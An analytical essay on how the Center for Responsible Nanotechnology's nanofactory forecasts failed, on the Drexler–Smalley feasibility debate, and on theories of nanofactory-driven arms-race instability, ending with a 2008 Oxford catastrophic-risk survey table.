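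In *A Goal Postponed*, the sixth of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenarios, early successes make nanofactories seem unnecessary. Zyvex announces in 2011 that it can build flat structures on silicon with every atom in its planned place. By 2017 researchers can make DNA structures large enough to see with the naked eye. Useful sensors and electronics follow, and American officials gradually apply the terms "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" to this work. Most scientists accept that molecular machines could build molecules someday, but they see little point in developing them when a $10,000 machine can already build a billion-atom structure in a week.

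Meanwhile, in the story, the Nanofactory Collaboration, which wants to build diamond atom by atom, cannot raise a few million dollars. Its delays reduce interest, which causes further delays. It makes its first small chunk of diamond in 2018. In 2022 it announces a complete blueprint and promises that, after a few more years of private funding, it will make products for $100 a kilogram. Other methods cost about $1,000 a milligram, or a billion dollars a kilogram, which is ten million times as much. Most people respond that they have heard such promises before.

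This story bends the group's one rule, since its nanofactory is still unbuilt in 2022. It is also the closer of the two to what happened. Its dates for individual advances were often wrong, but it was right that atomic-scale work could prosper while almost nobody funded the machine that worried CRN. The 2022 rule otherwise excluded the possibility that most needed discussion, that no nanofactory would arrive at all. The Foresight Institute's *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities* predicted at the time that many readers would think the dates too early.

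### The forecast dates and their outcome

CRN's original forecast, as Treder quoted it in 2008, was that molecular manufacturing "might" exist by 2010, "likely" would by 2015, and "almost certainly" would by 2020. In the revised version, "might" applied to 2010 to 2015, "more plausibly" replaced "likely" and applied to 2015 to 2020, and near-certainty applied to 2020 to 2025.

| CRN's confidence | Original date | Date reported in 2008 | Outcome by December 2026 |
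|---|---|---|---|
| Might | 2010 | 2010 to 2015 | No nanofactory; a "might" cannot fail |
| Likely, later "more plausibly" | 2015 | 2015 to 2020 | Wrong |
| Almost certainly | 2020 | 2020 to 2025 | Wrong |

CRN never attached percentages to these words. If "almost certainly" meant 95 per cent, CRN gave the present situation a 5 per cent chance. In 2003 its date for near-certainty was 2020, 17 years away. In 2008 it revised that date to a range whose far end, 2025, was again 17 years away, so by that later date the nanofactory had come no closer in five years.

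Treder instead wrote that mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and that the gap between them and CRN was steadily shrinking. He named no scientists or surveys. One looser forecast is still open. In the 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix said there was "very little doubt" that someone would develop the technology within three decades, that is, by 2033.

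Researchers have made progress since then, mostly in machines that do one thing. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester described a molecular ring that moves along a track, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain, though the machine takes hours to form each bond. Leigh's group later built a programmable molecular arm that moves a molecule between two reaction sites, letting the chemist choose among four products. In 2016 Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. In 2022 Zyvex Labs began selling a system that uses the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove hydrogen from silicon in lines less than a nanometre wide.

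These results fit the first of Phoenix's three stages, in which a computer directs the assembly of precise molecules. His second stage requires tools that make more tools, and nobody has general-purpose tools that can do this. Leigh's machine cannot make another ring and track, and the Zyvex system draws patterns on a surface but does not build any part of a microscope.

Work on complete nanofactories remains theoretical. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) presents the results of a workshop where participants were still proposing basic designs, with animated videos to show how the mechanisms would work. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research organisation in the field, did not publish a detailed experimental route to a first nanofactory until 2025. CRN had originally forecast that a nanofactory would almost certainly exist by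 2020.

Nanofactories may not have appeared because they are impossible, because they are much harder to build than their advocates thought, or because people did not try. Treder recognised part of this in 2008, when he wrote that there was a "huge difference" between showing that nanofactories would come someday and showing that they would come soon. The missed dates are strong evidence that nanofactories were not near. They are much weaker evidence that nobody can build one, and the less people tried, the weaker that evidence is.

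### Is a fabricator possible?

According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, Drexler first proposed in 1981 that machines could position molecules precisely enough to control where they react. His best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Smalley made two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

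Smalley argued that a reaction involves several atoms besides the one being moved, and that a machine would need a separate finger to hold each one. Because the fingers are made of atoms, they could not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He also argued that some atoms would stick to the finger carrying them, so the machine could not always release them in the right place.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, he pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, join molecules reliably without them. A fabricator would bring a reactive molecule to the right spot, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that a machine that worked like them could make the materials of living things but not steel or a crystal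 of silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they did not use water. Drexler pointed to mechanically controlled reactions without liquid, the subject of *Nanosystems*. Smalley remained convinced that pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the reaction an engineer wanted.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design nobody had proposed. Smalley also overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little of it. Oyabu and colleagues used mechanical force alone to remove and replace single silicon atoms, which shows that at least one reaction of the kind Drexler had in mind is possible.

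But Smalley's question about the chemistry was a good one. One reaction on one material is not enough for a factory, which needs a set of reactions that can build every shape in its design, millions of times over, with almost no mistakes. Phoenix acknowledged in 2005 that nobody had yet worked out and verified a complete set for building arbitrary shapes in a solid such as diamond. The Smalley debate could not settle the question, because that required experiments.

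Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who wrote *Soft Machines*, accepted that molecular machines are possible, since living cells are full of them. But he doubted that engineers should build them like tiny factory machinery, with stiff parts, bearings and gears, because matter behaves so differently at that scale.

Surfaces are part of the problem. Jones's blog post *Quotations for the week* repeats a saying usually credited to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, that God made solids but surfaces were the devil's work. An atom inside a diamond has a neighbour for each of its four bonds, but an atom at the surface lacks at least one and may bond with something else or shift out of place. In a diamond cube 200 nanometres wide, fewer than one atom in a hundred lies within a bond's length of the surface. In a cube one nanometre wide, about the smallest mechanical feature Phoenix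 planned to use, about two in three do, so engineers cannot assume that such a small part will keep the shape or strength of ordinary diamond.

Designers usually propose to cap the loose bonds with hydrogen. Phoenix also saw a possible advantage, because stiff, clean surfaces can sometimes slide over each other with very little friction. He said this depended on keeping them clean, and that it was too early to know which theoretical benefits of working in a vacuum would be useful in practice.

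Jones regarded the random motion caused by heat as a reason to copy biology. In water, a machine 100 nanometres long has almost no momentum, and molecules constantly bump into it from every side. Proteins are soft and make use of this motion. A fabricator would have to resist it, and a stiffer one would resist it better. The typical displacement of a spring at temperature *T* is √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *s* is the spring's stiffness.

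A diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 20 nanometres thick, held at one end, has a stiffness of about 24 newtons per metre at its tip, so thermal motion at room temperature would move the tip by about 0.013 nanometres. That is less than a tenth of the length of the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond (0.154 nanometres), which leaves plenty of margin. The tip of a rod of the same size with the stiffness of a typical protein, some 400 times lower, would move by about 0.26 nanometres and could easily miss its target.

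This was essentially Phoenix's reply. He wrote that nanoscale solids held together by strong bonds are less floppy than people often assume. He also argued that a machine doesn't always need atomic precision to make an atomically precise product. If it places larger molecular blocks at widely spaced sites, it only has to hit the right site rather than the one beside it. The ribosome works well with soft parts because it only adds the next link to a chain.

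The calculation supports Phoenix about the rod, but it assumes that a diamond arm already exists, with a tool tip and joints as stiff as the rod. The first machines might well be made of softer materials. Friction is a separate problem, because a factory with quadrillions of sliding parts would produce a lot of heat. Phoenix called waste heat significant but not insurmountable, and his design needed a large cooling plant.

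Jones also thought that advocates paid too much attention to making objects and too little to whether they would work. His slogan for this was "Matter is not digital", and Phoenix replied at length on CRN's blog. For Phoenix, the attraction of molecular manufacturing was that a computer could specify where each molecule went, much as it specifies each bit in a file. This does not refute Jones's point, because a motor may jam even if a computer has specified every bond in it. Its behaviour also depends on heat, stray molecules and forces between its surfaces.

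The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, examined the question because Congress had ordered a study in a 2003 law. The required topic was the feasibility of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules in a liquid arrange themselves into structures, but the committee also considered Drexler's proposals. CRN presented its case at a workshop in February 2005, where speakers from the Foresight Institute, Zyvex and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing also gave talks.

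In its December 2006 report, the committee accepted that people could calculate what Drexler's kind of manufacturing might do in theory. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems would achieve, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It also concluded that nobody could say which line of research would lead to systems much better than biological ones. The committee wanted funders to support researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

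Advocates were pleased with the report. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, Christine Peterson welcomed the call for proof-of-principle studies and asked the National Nanotechnology Initiative to fund them. She guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and the Foresight Institute's board, had influenced this part of the report. On his blog in January 2010, Drexler called the report the most credible study of molecular manufacturing to date.

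The report gave CRN only limited support, because CRN's warnings depended on speeds, error rates and copying times that the committee thought nobody could predict. But it also undercut the claim that science had ruled the technology out. The committee, which had no stake in CRN's campaign, had looked at the calculations, found no disproof and asked for experiments.

The position had hardly changed by June 2015, when a GiveWell review found little explicit academic attention to atomically precise manufacturing, although DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active fields. The review also appeared under the name of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then part of GiveWell. The researchers called it a "shallow overview", done in a fixed amount of time and with less vetting than GiveWell's usual recommendations. It is therefore weak evidence about the physics,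 but decent evidence that no large research effort was under way in public.

### Why so few people tried

Phoenix and Treder thought the chief obstacle was that scientists had failed to see how powerful the approach was. They told Rawstern in 2005 that the main breakthrough needed was "not in science, but in scientists". They believed that an engineering effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could develop molecular manufacturing already, or would soon be able to. One of the thirty studies was on whether the idea was so counterintuitive that people underestimated it. Phoenix was more measured in *Time and Nanotech*, a letter to *The Scientist*, where he wrote that some prominent researchers denied that molecular manufacturing could work, others thought it could, and many were unsure.

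Drexler said in Physics Today's *Scholars probe nanotechnology's promise and its potential problems* that "through the quirks of politics, the mainstream has rejected the original goal", and that young researchers had learned to think of molecular manufacturing as a threat to their careers. Treder saw the same neglect in a report on the social effects of nanotechnology by the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research. He complained in the Foresight Institute's *NSF misses the point on nanotechnology* that the report left out molecular manufacturing and was "simply off-topic".

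The people running American nanotechnology gave other reasons. Smalley, who had helped persuade Congress to fund the field, thought the chemistry was wrong and the idea harmful. He ended his exchange with Drexler by accusing Drexler and his followers of scaring children with stories of self-copying robots. Business leaders also worried that frightening stories about a machine that did not exist could bring public hostility or new rules for the coatings, powders and instruments their companies were selling.

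The Foresight Institute's *Questioning why molecular manufacturing is dismissed* reproduces a column by Simon Smith, who asked why the leaders would respond to molecular manufacturing at all if there was nothing to it. He suspected that they privately considered it possible. That doesn't follow, because a trade association has the same reason to disown a frightening idea whether it is true or false, as long as the public believes it.

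Both accounts can be right. Many scientists sincerely rejected Drexler's chemistry, and they also had money and reputations to protect from association with grey goo. If researchers stayed away partly because the subject could damage their careers, the lack of progress is poor evidence that a fabricator is impossible. The missing research also leaves CRN's dates with little support, because nobody could build a fabricator by 2015 without it.

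A few projects encouraged CRN. *Nano Tomorrows* mentions a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems", a call by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for proposals on building structures with microscope tips, and British grants for machines that would build materials molecule by molecule. The British grants came from the IDEAS Factory programme, whose participants were to work towards a "matter compiler", a device that would build atomically precise products under computer control. Phoenix predicted in ScienceBlog's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotech Policy Gap* that the programme would lead other scientists to adopt molecular manufacturing as a goal. Jones, who directed it, was a prominent critic of Drexler's designs but was willing to see what experiments could do.

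The trend did not follow. In 2010 Drexler still thought the critical problem was institutions and focus, and that the science was in better shape. In 2014 Phoenix estimated spending on nanotechnology in the original sense at about $1 million a year. At that rate, the field would take a century to spend the $100 million he had once thought might be enough for a successful programme after a decade of progress elsewhere.

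His estimate left out secret projects, which nobody can rule out completely. A government could hide a laboratory for years, as the Americans and Chinese do in CRN's first scenario. A factory that copies itself in a day and makes weapons by the tonne would be harder to hide for long, at least if the government used it, and there has been no public trace of one.

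## Why a nanofactory arms race was expected to be unstable

The claim that nanofactories would cause an unstable arms race rests on theory, most of it taken from the study of nuclear weapons. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, made the fullest version of the argument before CRN was founded. He argued that hostile countries with self-copying factories could not keep a stable armed peace, even if they were equally strong. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, thought advanced artificial intelligence might have much the same effect by itself. CRN's founders later added their own reasons, mostly about secrecy, fast weapons design and the decline of trade.

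Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy. Arms race stability means that surging ahead in a build-up brings no significant advantage, because the other side will match any increase and small differences in numbers don't matter much. Crisis stability means that striking or mobilising first brings no significant advantage. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, defines crisis stability more narrowly, to mean that nuclear powers don't escalate to nuclear weapons, deliberately or by mistake, even in a crisis or a conventional war.

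A confrontation can have one kind of stability without the other. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for decades, but from the 1960s each expected the other to destroy it if it struck first. Stability also depends on how a country deploys its weapons. Chyba gives the example of a missile that carries several warheads. If the missile sits in a silo, an enemy has a reason to strike first because it can destroy all of those warheads with one or two of its own, but it cannot target a missile on a submarine that nobody can find.

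Gubrud expected nanofactories to undermine both kinds of stability. Self-copying production would make it dangerous to fall behind in a build-up, and the build-up would then make it dangerous to wait for the other side to attack.

### The cost of a late start

Gubrud assumed that self-copying machines might duplicate themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. Within hours they could multiply to the limit of the available materials and energy. They would build a second set of machines to make the weapons, and the whole build-up could take as little as a day. He thought early systems would be slower and would need special facilities such as vats of fluid.

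Each generation of copying that a country missed would roughly halve its strength relative to its opponent's. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one imbalance might assure the stronger side of success in a surprise attack. A government would therefore have to start copying as soon as it saw a hostile neighbour do so, and it would have reason to start first.

The pressure to arm would exist even before any country began building weapons, because a country with nanofactories could multiply its arsenal many times over at little cost, and every rival would know it. Gubrud doubted that governments would leave so much capacity unused for long. He pointed out that they had also foreseen the danger of nuclear weapons and had still ended up with thousands of missiles minutes from their targets.

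His argument can be expressed as a formula. If two countries have identical machines with a doubling time of *T* hours, and the second country starts *L* hours after the first, then the first has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as many machines as the second while both are doubling. With a doubling time of fifteen minutes and a delay of one hour, the leader is four doublings ahead and has 16 times as many machines.

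This growth can't continue indefinitely. Suppose each country has enough material and energy for 30 doublings, or about a billion machines. The leader reaches that limit after 7.5 hours, when its rival has about 67 million machines. The rival keeps doubling every fifteen minutes and catches up after 8.5 hours.

The leader outnumbers its rival 16 to 1 from the end of the first hour, but at that point it has only 16 machines, too few to matter militarily. The ratio matters at the end, when there are enough machines to win a war. From 7.5 to 8.5 hours, the leader has its full strength and the rival does not. The leader knows this advantage will soon be gone, so if it ever means to use it, that hour is the time to do so. The rival can work this out too and may decide to act first.

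Two countries with the same number of nanofactories may have different numbers of weapons. If each country switches to making weapons when it reaches the limit on factories, and both then produce at the same steady rate, the leader has twice as many weapons after 9.5 hours and 25% more after 12.5 hours. The two arsenals become equal only if the limit applies to weapons as well as factories, as it would if both countries ran out of material.

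A great deal depends on the doubling time. The table keeps the limit of 30 doublings and varies the other two figures.

| Doubling time | Rival's delay | Leader's advantage while both are doubling | Leader reaches limit | Rival reaches limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 7.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 15 minutes | 1 day | Leader finishes before rival starts | 7.5 hours | 31.5 hours |
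| 12 hours | 1 day | 4 to 1 | 15 days | 16 days |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 1.03 to 1 | 30 days | 30 days and 1 hour |
| 1 day | 1 week | 128 to 1 | 30 days | 37 days |
| 1 day | 90 days | Leader finishes before rival starts | 30 days | 120 days |

With a doubling time of one day, an hour's delay gives the leader an advantage of only 3 per cent, too little to be a reason for war. It would take a four-day delay to produce the same 16 to 1 advantage. Phoenix expected his factory to copy itself in nine to twelve hours, which is much closer to one day than to Gubrud's fifteen minutes. Governments would have days to notice a build-up, argue about it and perhaps negotiate. That doesn't help much if the build-up is secret, because a rival might then be weeks or months late.

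Gubrud recognised that the two countries would not really be equal. If the late starter's machines double in 12 minutes and the leader's take 15, the late starter draws level after five hours and reaches the limit after seven, half an hour before the leader. If both double in 15 minutes but the late starter has four times the resources, it passes the leader after 8.5 hours and leads by 4 to 1 half an hour later.

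Differences between countries could make a crisis worse. Gubrud thought that a country with poorer technology or fewer resources might start early and in secret, and then feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. An established power might attack a fast-growing competitor because it expected to be overtaken.

### Enemies in the same water

Gubrud's case for crisis instability is strongest in places that no country owns, above all the oceans and space. He expected that in an advanced arms race, both sides would fill the sea with small fighting machines, and the two fleets would be mixed throughout the water. Either side could then ambush the other everywhere at once by sending its machines a coded order shortly beforehand, and the victim could not pass on a warning faster than light.

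The advantage of surprise grows with the build-up. If each side puts a thousand times as many machines into the same volume of sea, the typical distance between enemies falls to a tenth, and an attacker moving at a given speed reaches its target in a tenth of the time. So even an equal build-up would make striking first more attractive. Gubrud thought space would be worse, since some weapons there could hit at or near the speed of light. On land, where borders keep the forces apart, warning times would become very short but would not keep shrinking towards zero.

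In the nuclear arms race, the sea was the most stabilising place to keep missiles, because neither side could be sure of finding the other's submarines. In a nanofactory arms race, Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident submarine.

Much of this is guesswork about weapons that nobody has designed, but the geometry is sound and applies to any two forces that mix at close range. A successful ambush might not win the war, because the victim's factories would still be at home, doubling in number as fast as the attacker's. If an attack destroyed 99.9 per cent of them, the survivors could restore the original number in ten doublings, which would take two and a half hours on Gubrud's figure and ten days with a one-day doubling time. An attacker would therefore have to find almost every factory, or keep attacking until it did. Factories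 that are easy to hide would make this difficult. This might discourage a first strike, but it might also convince a government that had begun one that it could not safely stop.

### CRN's comparison with nuclear weapons

CRN's founders wrote more about what governments would know of each other than about the mechanics of combat. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix argued that rapid development of new weapons would leave less opportunity for surveillance and more uncertainty about what an enemy could soon do. He thought a fairly small international effort had been able to keep some control of nuclear technology because it has only a few uses, such as bombs, power stations and cancer treatment. A nanofactory, however, would make ordinary goods and weapons with the same equipment.

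Nuclear weapons also take large research programmes and industrial plants, which outsiders can track. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, expected that a country with nanofactories could finish designing a weapon and then make vast numbers of it overnight. Its neighbours could not infer from its current arsenal what it would have a week later. Nanofactories would also be easy to conceal. Phoenix and Treder's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) suggests that someone could smuggle a small "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum, and use it to build larger ones.

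The weapons would not have to be sophisticated, either. In *Systems of Mass Disruption*, Treder (2007) imagined millions of weapons similar to Molotov cocktails being delivered to precise targets, with almost nothing for a detector to find beforehand.

The claim about concealment is convincing for one small machine but much less so for a military build-up. By Phoenix's figures, a thousand tabletop factories running at full speed would give off about 200 megawatts of heat, and someone would have to supply the electricity. A government could hardly hide such a site, though it could disguise its purpose. Inspectors would have the most trouble early on, when there was least to detect.

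Fast prototyping would widen the gap between what a government had and what its rivals knew it had. Chyba argues that such a gap is dangerous because states that can't see a rival's progress tend to assume the worst, and may adopt a posture in which they would use nuclear weapons more readily. Chyba contrasts missile defences, which a country has to test where its rivals can watch, with cyber weapons, where progress may stay unknown until someone uses them. Chyba also notes that technology can advance faster than negotiators can regulate it. Weapons that changed every few weeks would be an extreme case of this problem.

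Software might slow the development of new weapons, however. In their chapter for a book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Phoenix and Treder conceded that it is much easier to paste a motor into a computer design than to control that motor in a working robot. They expected software to take most of the effort in developing "smart" weapons. A nanofactory would shorten the time spent making and remaking hardware, so a country with good designs and poor software would gain less than CRN's broader warnings imply.

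An unsigned press-kit page, Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, adds that the weapons would be harder to stockpile than nuclear bombs because they would become obsolete almost immediately. A nuclear power can fall behind in design and remain safe, because a warhead from the 1970s can still destroy a city, but a country that relied on last month's small robots might not be safe. Treder, by contrast, expected countries to stockpile huge numbers of weapons. The two claims are compatible if countries store factories, material and designs, and make the weapons when they want them.

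Nanofactories would pose a problem for arms control, which has mostly worked by counting missiles, bombers and warheads. Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007) quotes a review in which Treder highlighted the German physicist Jürgen Altmann's warning that making almost unlimited arms at little cost "would contradict the very idea of quantitative arms control".

CRN also expected a nanofactory race to involve more countries. Phoenix and Treder argued that the Cold War standoff was comparatively stable because it had only two main players, who reached rough parity. Ten rivals form 45 pairs instead of one, and a build-up meant to match one neighbour may frighten another. The nuclear case has become more complicated since they wrote. UNIDIR's *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a race among China, Russia and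 the United States while the three are scarcely talking to each other.

Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that a government that doesn't know what its enemy has may become more cautious. But it may also attack to stop the enemy from getting more. They feared that nanofactories would also make attacking more attractive, since remote-controlled robots could occupy territory without risking the aggressor's soldiers. And if a victor could quickly rebuild whatever it had destroyed, the damage would be less of a reason to avoid war.

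### Trade as a restraint on war

Treder thought that mutually assured destruction and countries' dependence on one another for trade had prevented a third world war, and that nanofactories threatened both. If every country could make what it needed from local materials and cheap solar power, it would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers and customers.

Phoenix and Treder repeated the argument in their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, writing that trading partners, like democracies, rarely attack one another. They expected some trade in information, including product designs, to survive, but did not think it would reliably restrain anyone, because designs are easy to copy and countries would quarrel over theft.

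Gubrud had similarly argued that countries would lose a shared interest in peace as trade declined. He expected molecular manufacturing to open up the deep oceans, Antarctica and space to large-scale mining and construction at the same time, giving countries new territory to fight over. He considered this the issue most likely to cause serious hostility even between democracies.

It is hard to know how strongly trade discourages war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little for most of the Cold War but never fought directly, and the main reason must have been nuclear deterrence or luck. Self-sufficiency would also remove some causes of war. Treder imagined countries that no longer needed imported oil, but he gave this possible benefit much less attention than the danger.

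His argument is more persuasive about the transition. He pointed out that China's economy relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and he feared that violence could follow when foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods. A government whose export industries had collapsed in a year or two might be harder to deal with than one that had never had such industries. His argument depends on civilians adopting nanofactories quickly, which could take much longer than a military build-up.

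### Whether anyone could gain a decisive lead

If one country got nanofactories well before the others, there might be no race at all. Treder (2006), in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, compared this with Pizarro's victory over the Incas in 1532, when 169 men overwhelmed an army of 80,000 in a day. He thought that a small country with nanofactories could defeat even the United States. Such a war might end very quickly, while one between two countries with nanofactories could last a long time and kill billions. (Gubrud expected any war fought with these weapons to be "inhumanly fast".)

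Gubrud doubted that anyone would get so far ahead. Many countries were doing the underlying research, and in 1997 nobody was close to a working assembler. He thought the cost of success would rise steeply the earlier a country tried to achieve it, so even a very expensive national project would buy a lead of at most a few years. He expected several countries to develop the technology at about the same time. He also thought a democratic government would probably be unwilling to attack a large country that had done nothing to provoke it.

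Phoenix and Treder disagreed. Given rapid copying and designs prepared in advance, they wrote, "even a few months' advantage could be decisive". The arithmetic supports them, at least for numbers of machines. With a one-day doubling time, a country that started 90 days early would finish all 30 doublings two months before its rival made its first copy. With Gubrud's own figure of fifteen minutes, a one-day lead would be enough. Countries that got nanofactories within the same year, a small gap in industrial history, could therefore still be far apart in the arms race he described.

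His doubts about whether the leading country would attack are harder to answer with arithmetic. Phoenix and Treder tried to show that it would have to attack. If everyone believes that the first country to develop nanofactories will immediately disarm the rest, a country that develops them without being attacked can conclude that it is the first. It also knows that this certainty is temporary, so it attacks at once.

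The reasoning works only if every government accepts it and acts on it. In CRN's first scenario, China succeeds three years after the United States without having been attacked. If its leaders had followed Phoenix and Treder's logic, they would have wrongly concluded that they were first. A government that understood this would be less sure of its position and might hesitate. Phoenix and Treder also warned that trying to secure a lead by force could cause the war it was meant to avoid.

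Gubrud doubted that anyone would gain a decisive lead, but he did not think this made the world much safer. Rivals would still fear that someone might, and he regarded this fear as the most compelling reason to expect a race.

### Nuclear weapons and defences against them

Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent, even against a rival with a nanofactory, until nanotechnology was very advanced. No material survives a nuclear fireball, and small molecular machines may be especially sensitive to radiation. He doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear power even with very advanced nanotechnology.

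He also described how deterrence might eventually fail. Machines could dig deep tunnels and equip them with sealed life support, letting a country shelter its whole population. Large numbers of small interceptors could destroy many incoming missiles. Insect-sized devices could get into an enemy's bases and disable the weapons before anyone launched them. A country already in a crisis might be able to build the shelters within days, which its enemies would probably take as preparation for an attack.

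Chyba argues that defences can help or harm stability. Better protection against disease reassures everyone. But a missile defence may be dangerous if it can stop the few missiles an enemy would have left after a first strike, because it makes that strike look possible.

Near-perfect defence would be very hard to achieve. Against 1,500 warheads, a system that stopped 99 per cent would still let 15 through, enough to destroy 15 cities. The insects could be more effective, but a commander could not be sure they would work without trying them, and a failed attempt might start the nuclear war it was supposed to prevent.

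The other side would also respond. Gubrud estimated that countries such as China and India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with conventional technology, and the United States hundreds of thousands. He could easily imagine nanofactories producing millions. He also thought governments might build weapons to spread radioactivity over large areas, since that would disable the small machines along with everything living. The result could be a new balance of terror, which he thought might still be unstable.

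Nuclear deterrence is a good objection to the idea that the first nanofactory would quickly let its owner take over the world. It is a weaker objection to the arms race, because deterrence gives governments another kind of weapon to build. It also protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them.

### What a power shortage would do to a lead

The race Gubrud describes slows down when the competitors run out of material and energy. They would probably reach that limit well before 30 doublings. With a one-day doubling time, a project with one gigawatt of spare power stops doubling after about two weeks.

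Suppose two countries each have one gigawatt of power, and one starts a week after the other. For the first two weeks, the leader's factories multiply exponentially, and it is ahead by 128 to 1 when it runs short of power on day 14. After that it can add only about 12,000 factories a day. Its advantage falls to about 6 to 1 by day 21 and 1.7 to 1 by day 30. The leader still has 84,000 more factories than its rival, but this gap no longer grows.

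If the late starter has ten gigawatts, it keeps doubling its factories for three days longer than the leader did, and then adds ten times as many each day as the leader does. It overtakes the leader on day 25, despite starting a week late.

In the pure doubling model, a small country with a head start beats a large one that hesitates. Once power is scarce, a large country can start somewhat late and still catch up, so a small one is ahead only briefly. The outcome then depends less on chance, but the small country has, if anything, a stronger incentive to use its lead at once.

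Solar collectors could relieve the shortage, as Phoenix suggested, but they would cover many square miles and be easy to see and to bomb.

### Instability without nanofactories

Altmann (2005) approached the subject from existing military research. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, he estimated that the United States was spending between a quarter and a third of its federal nanotechnology money on military work, four to ten times as much as the rest of the world spent on such work. He was mainly interested in what ordinary nanotechnology might allow, such as smaller computers, lighter materials, and tiny sensors and robots. Most of the applications he considered were ten or more years away.

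Altmann feared that all the military applications he considered could lead to arms races and proliferation, and thought that small battlefield sensors and especially armed autonomous systems could reduce military stability. In his later book, *Military Nanotechnology*, he discussed small, accurate missiles that could hit sensitive points of strategic importance. If conventional weapons could reach a country's nuclear forces or command posts, its government might fear losing its nuclear deterrent and feel pressure to use it early.

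Altmann wanted a person to make every decision to fire, but admitted that governments would find this rule hard to keep when crewless machines were constantly watching and threatening each other. Inspectors could not easily check compliance, since an owner could make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous by changing its software.

This is a milder version of Gubrud's mixed fleets, and it needs no self-copying factory. Armed drones have since become common, and they are made in ordinary factories. Altmann's work therefore supports the view that cheap, small, automated weapons can shorten the time for decisions and make a crisis more dangerous. It gives less support to CRN's belief that one invention would bring this about suddenly. Altmann treated molecular nanotechnology separately, as futuristic concepts that might never materialise.

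The most optimistic assessment comes from Umbrello and Baum (2018), two researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, a study of the effects of atomically precise manufacturing, they thought the usual fears about war might be overstated. Of about 200 countries, only ten had ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those had waged an open-ended arms race. They saw no comparable races in chemical or biological weapons.

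The history is less reassuring than it sounds, because both superpowers accumulated tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and UNIDIR now counts three countries in the nuclear race. It may also be a poor guide to nanofactories. One reason so few countries have nuclear weapons is that they are expensive and hard to make in secret, and CRN expected neither to be true of nanofactory weapons.

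Umbrello and Baum's second argument, which is more original, is that nanofactories might make countries willing to give up their nuclear arsenals. They wrote that most states have been moving towards less destructive, more accurate weapons, which nanofactories could produce cheaply. The benefit of giving up nuclear weapons could be very large, because even a limited nuclear war might darken the sky and cause widespread starvation. They accepted that governments would be more likely to use precise conventional weapons than nuclear ones, but thought that states could deter each other with them without risking destruction on that scale if deterrence failed.

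Altmann was worried about similar weapons. A cheap, accurate missile might persuade a government that it no longer needs nuclear weapons, or persuade its rival that those weapons are now vulnerable. The outcome would depend on how many missiles each side had, where they were, and whether the two governments trusted each other enough to disarm together. Gubrud's case centred on how rapid copying would affect that trust, which Umbrello and Baum did not examine.

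Umbrello and Baum were more concerned about terrorists and rogue states, which could use small, powerful arsenals to cause global harm. Better sensors would help other countries find these arsenals, and nanofactories might also speed up vaccines against biological attack. Umbrello and Baum gave no numerical estimates, but they thought the benefits and harms might well cancel out. They tentatively expected a net benefit, because few groups want to cause global destruction and surveillance might catch those that do.

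### The 2008 Oxford survey

In an informal questionnaire, participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for nanotechnology and some of the other risks, as reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
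|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |

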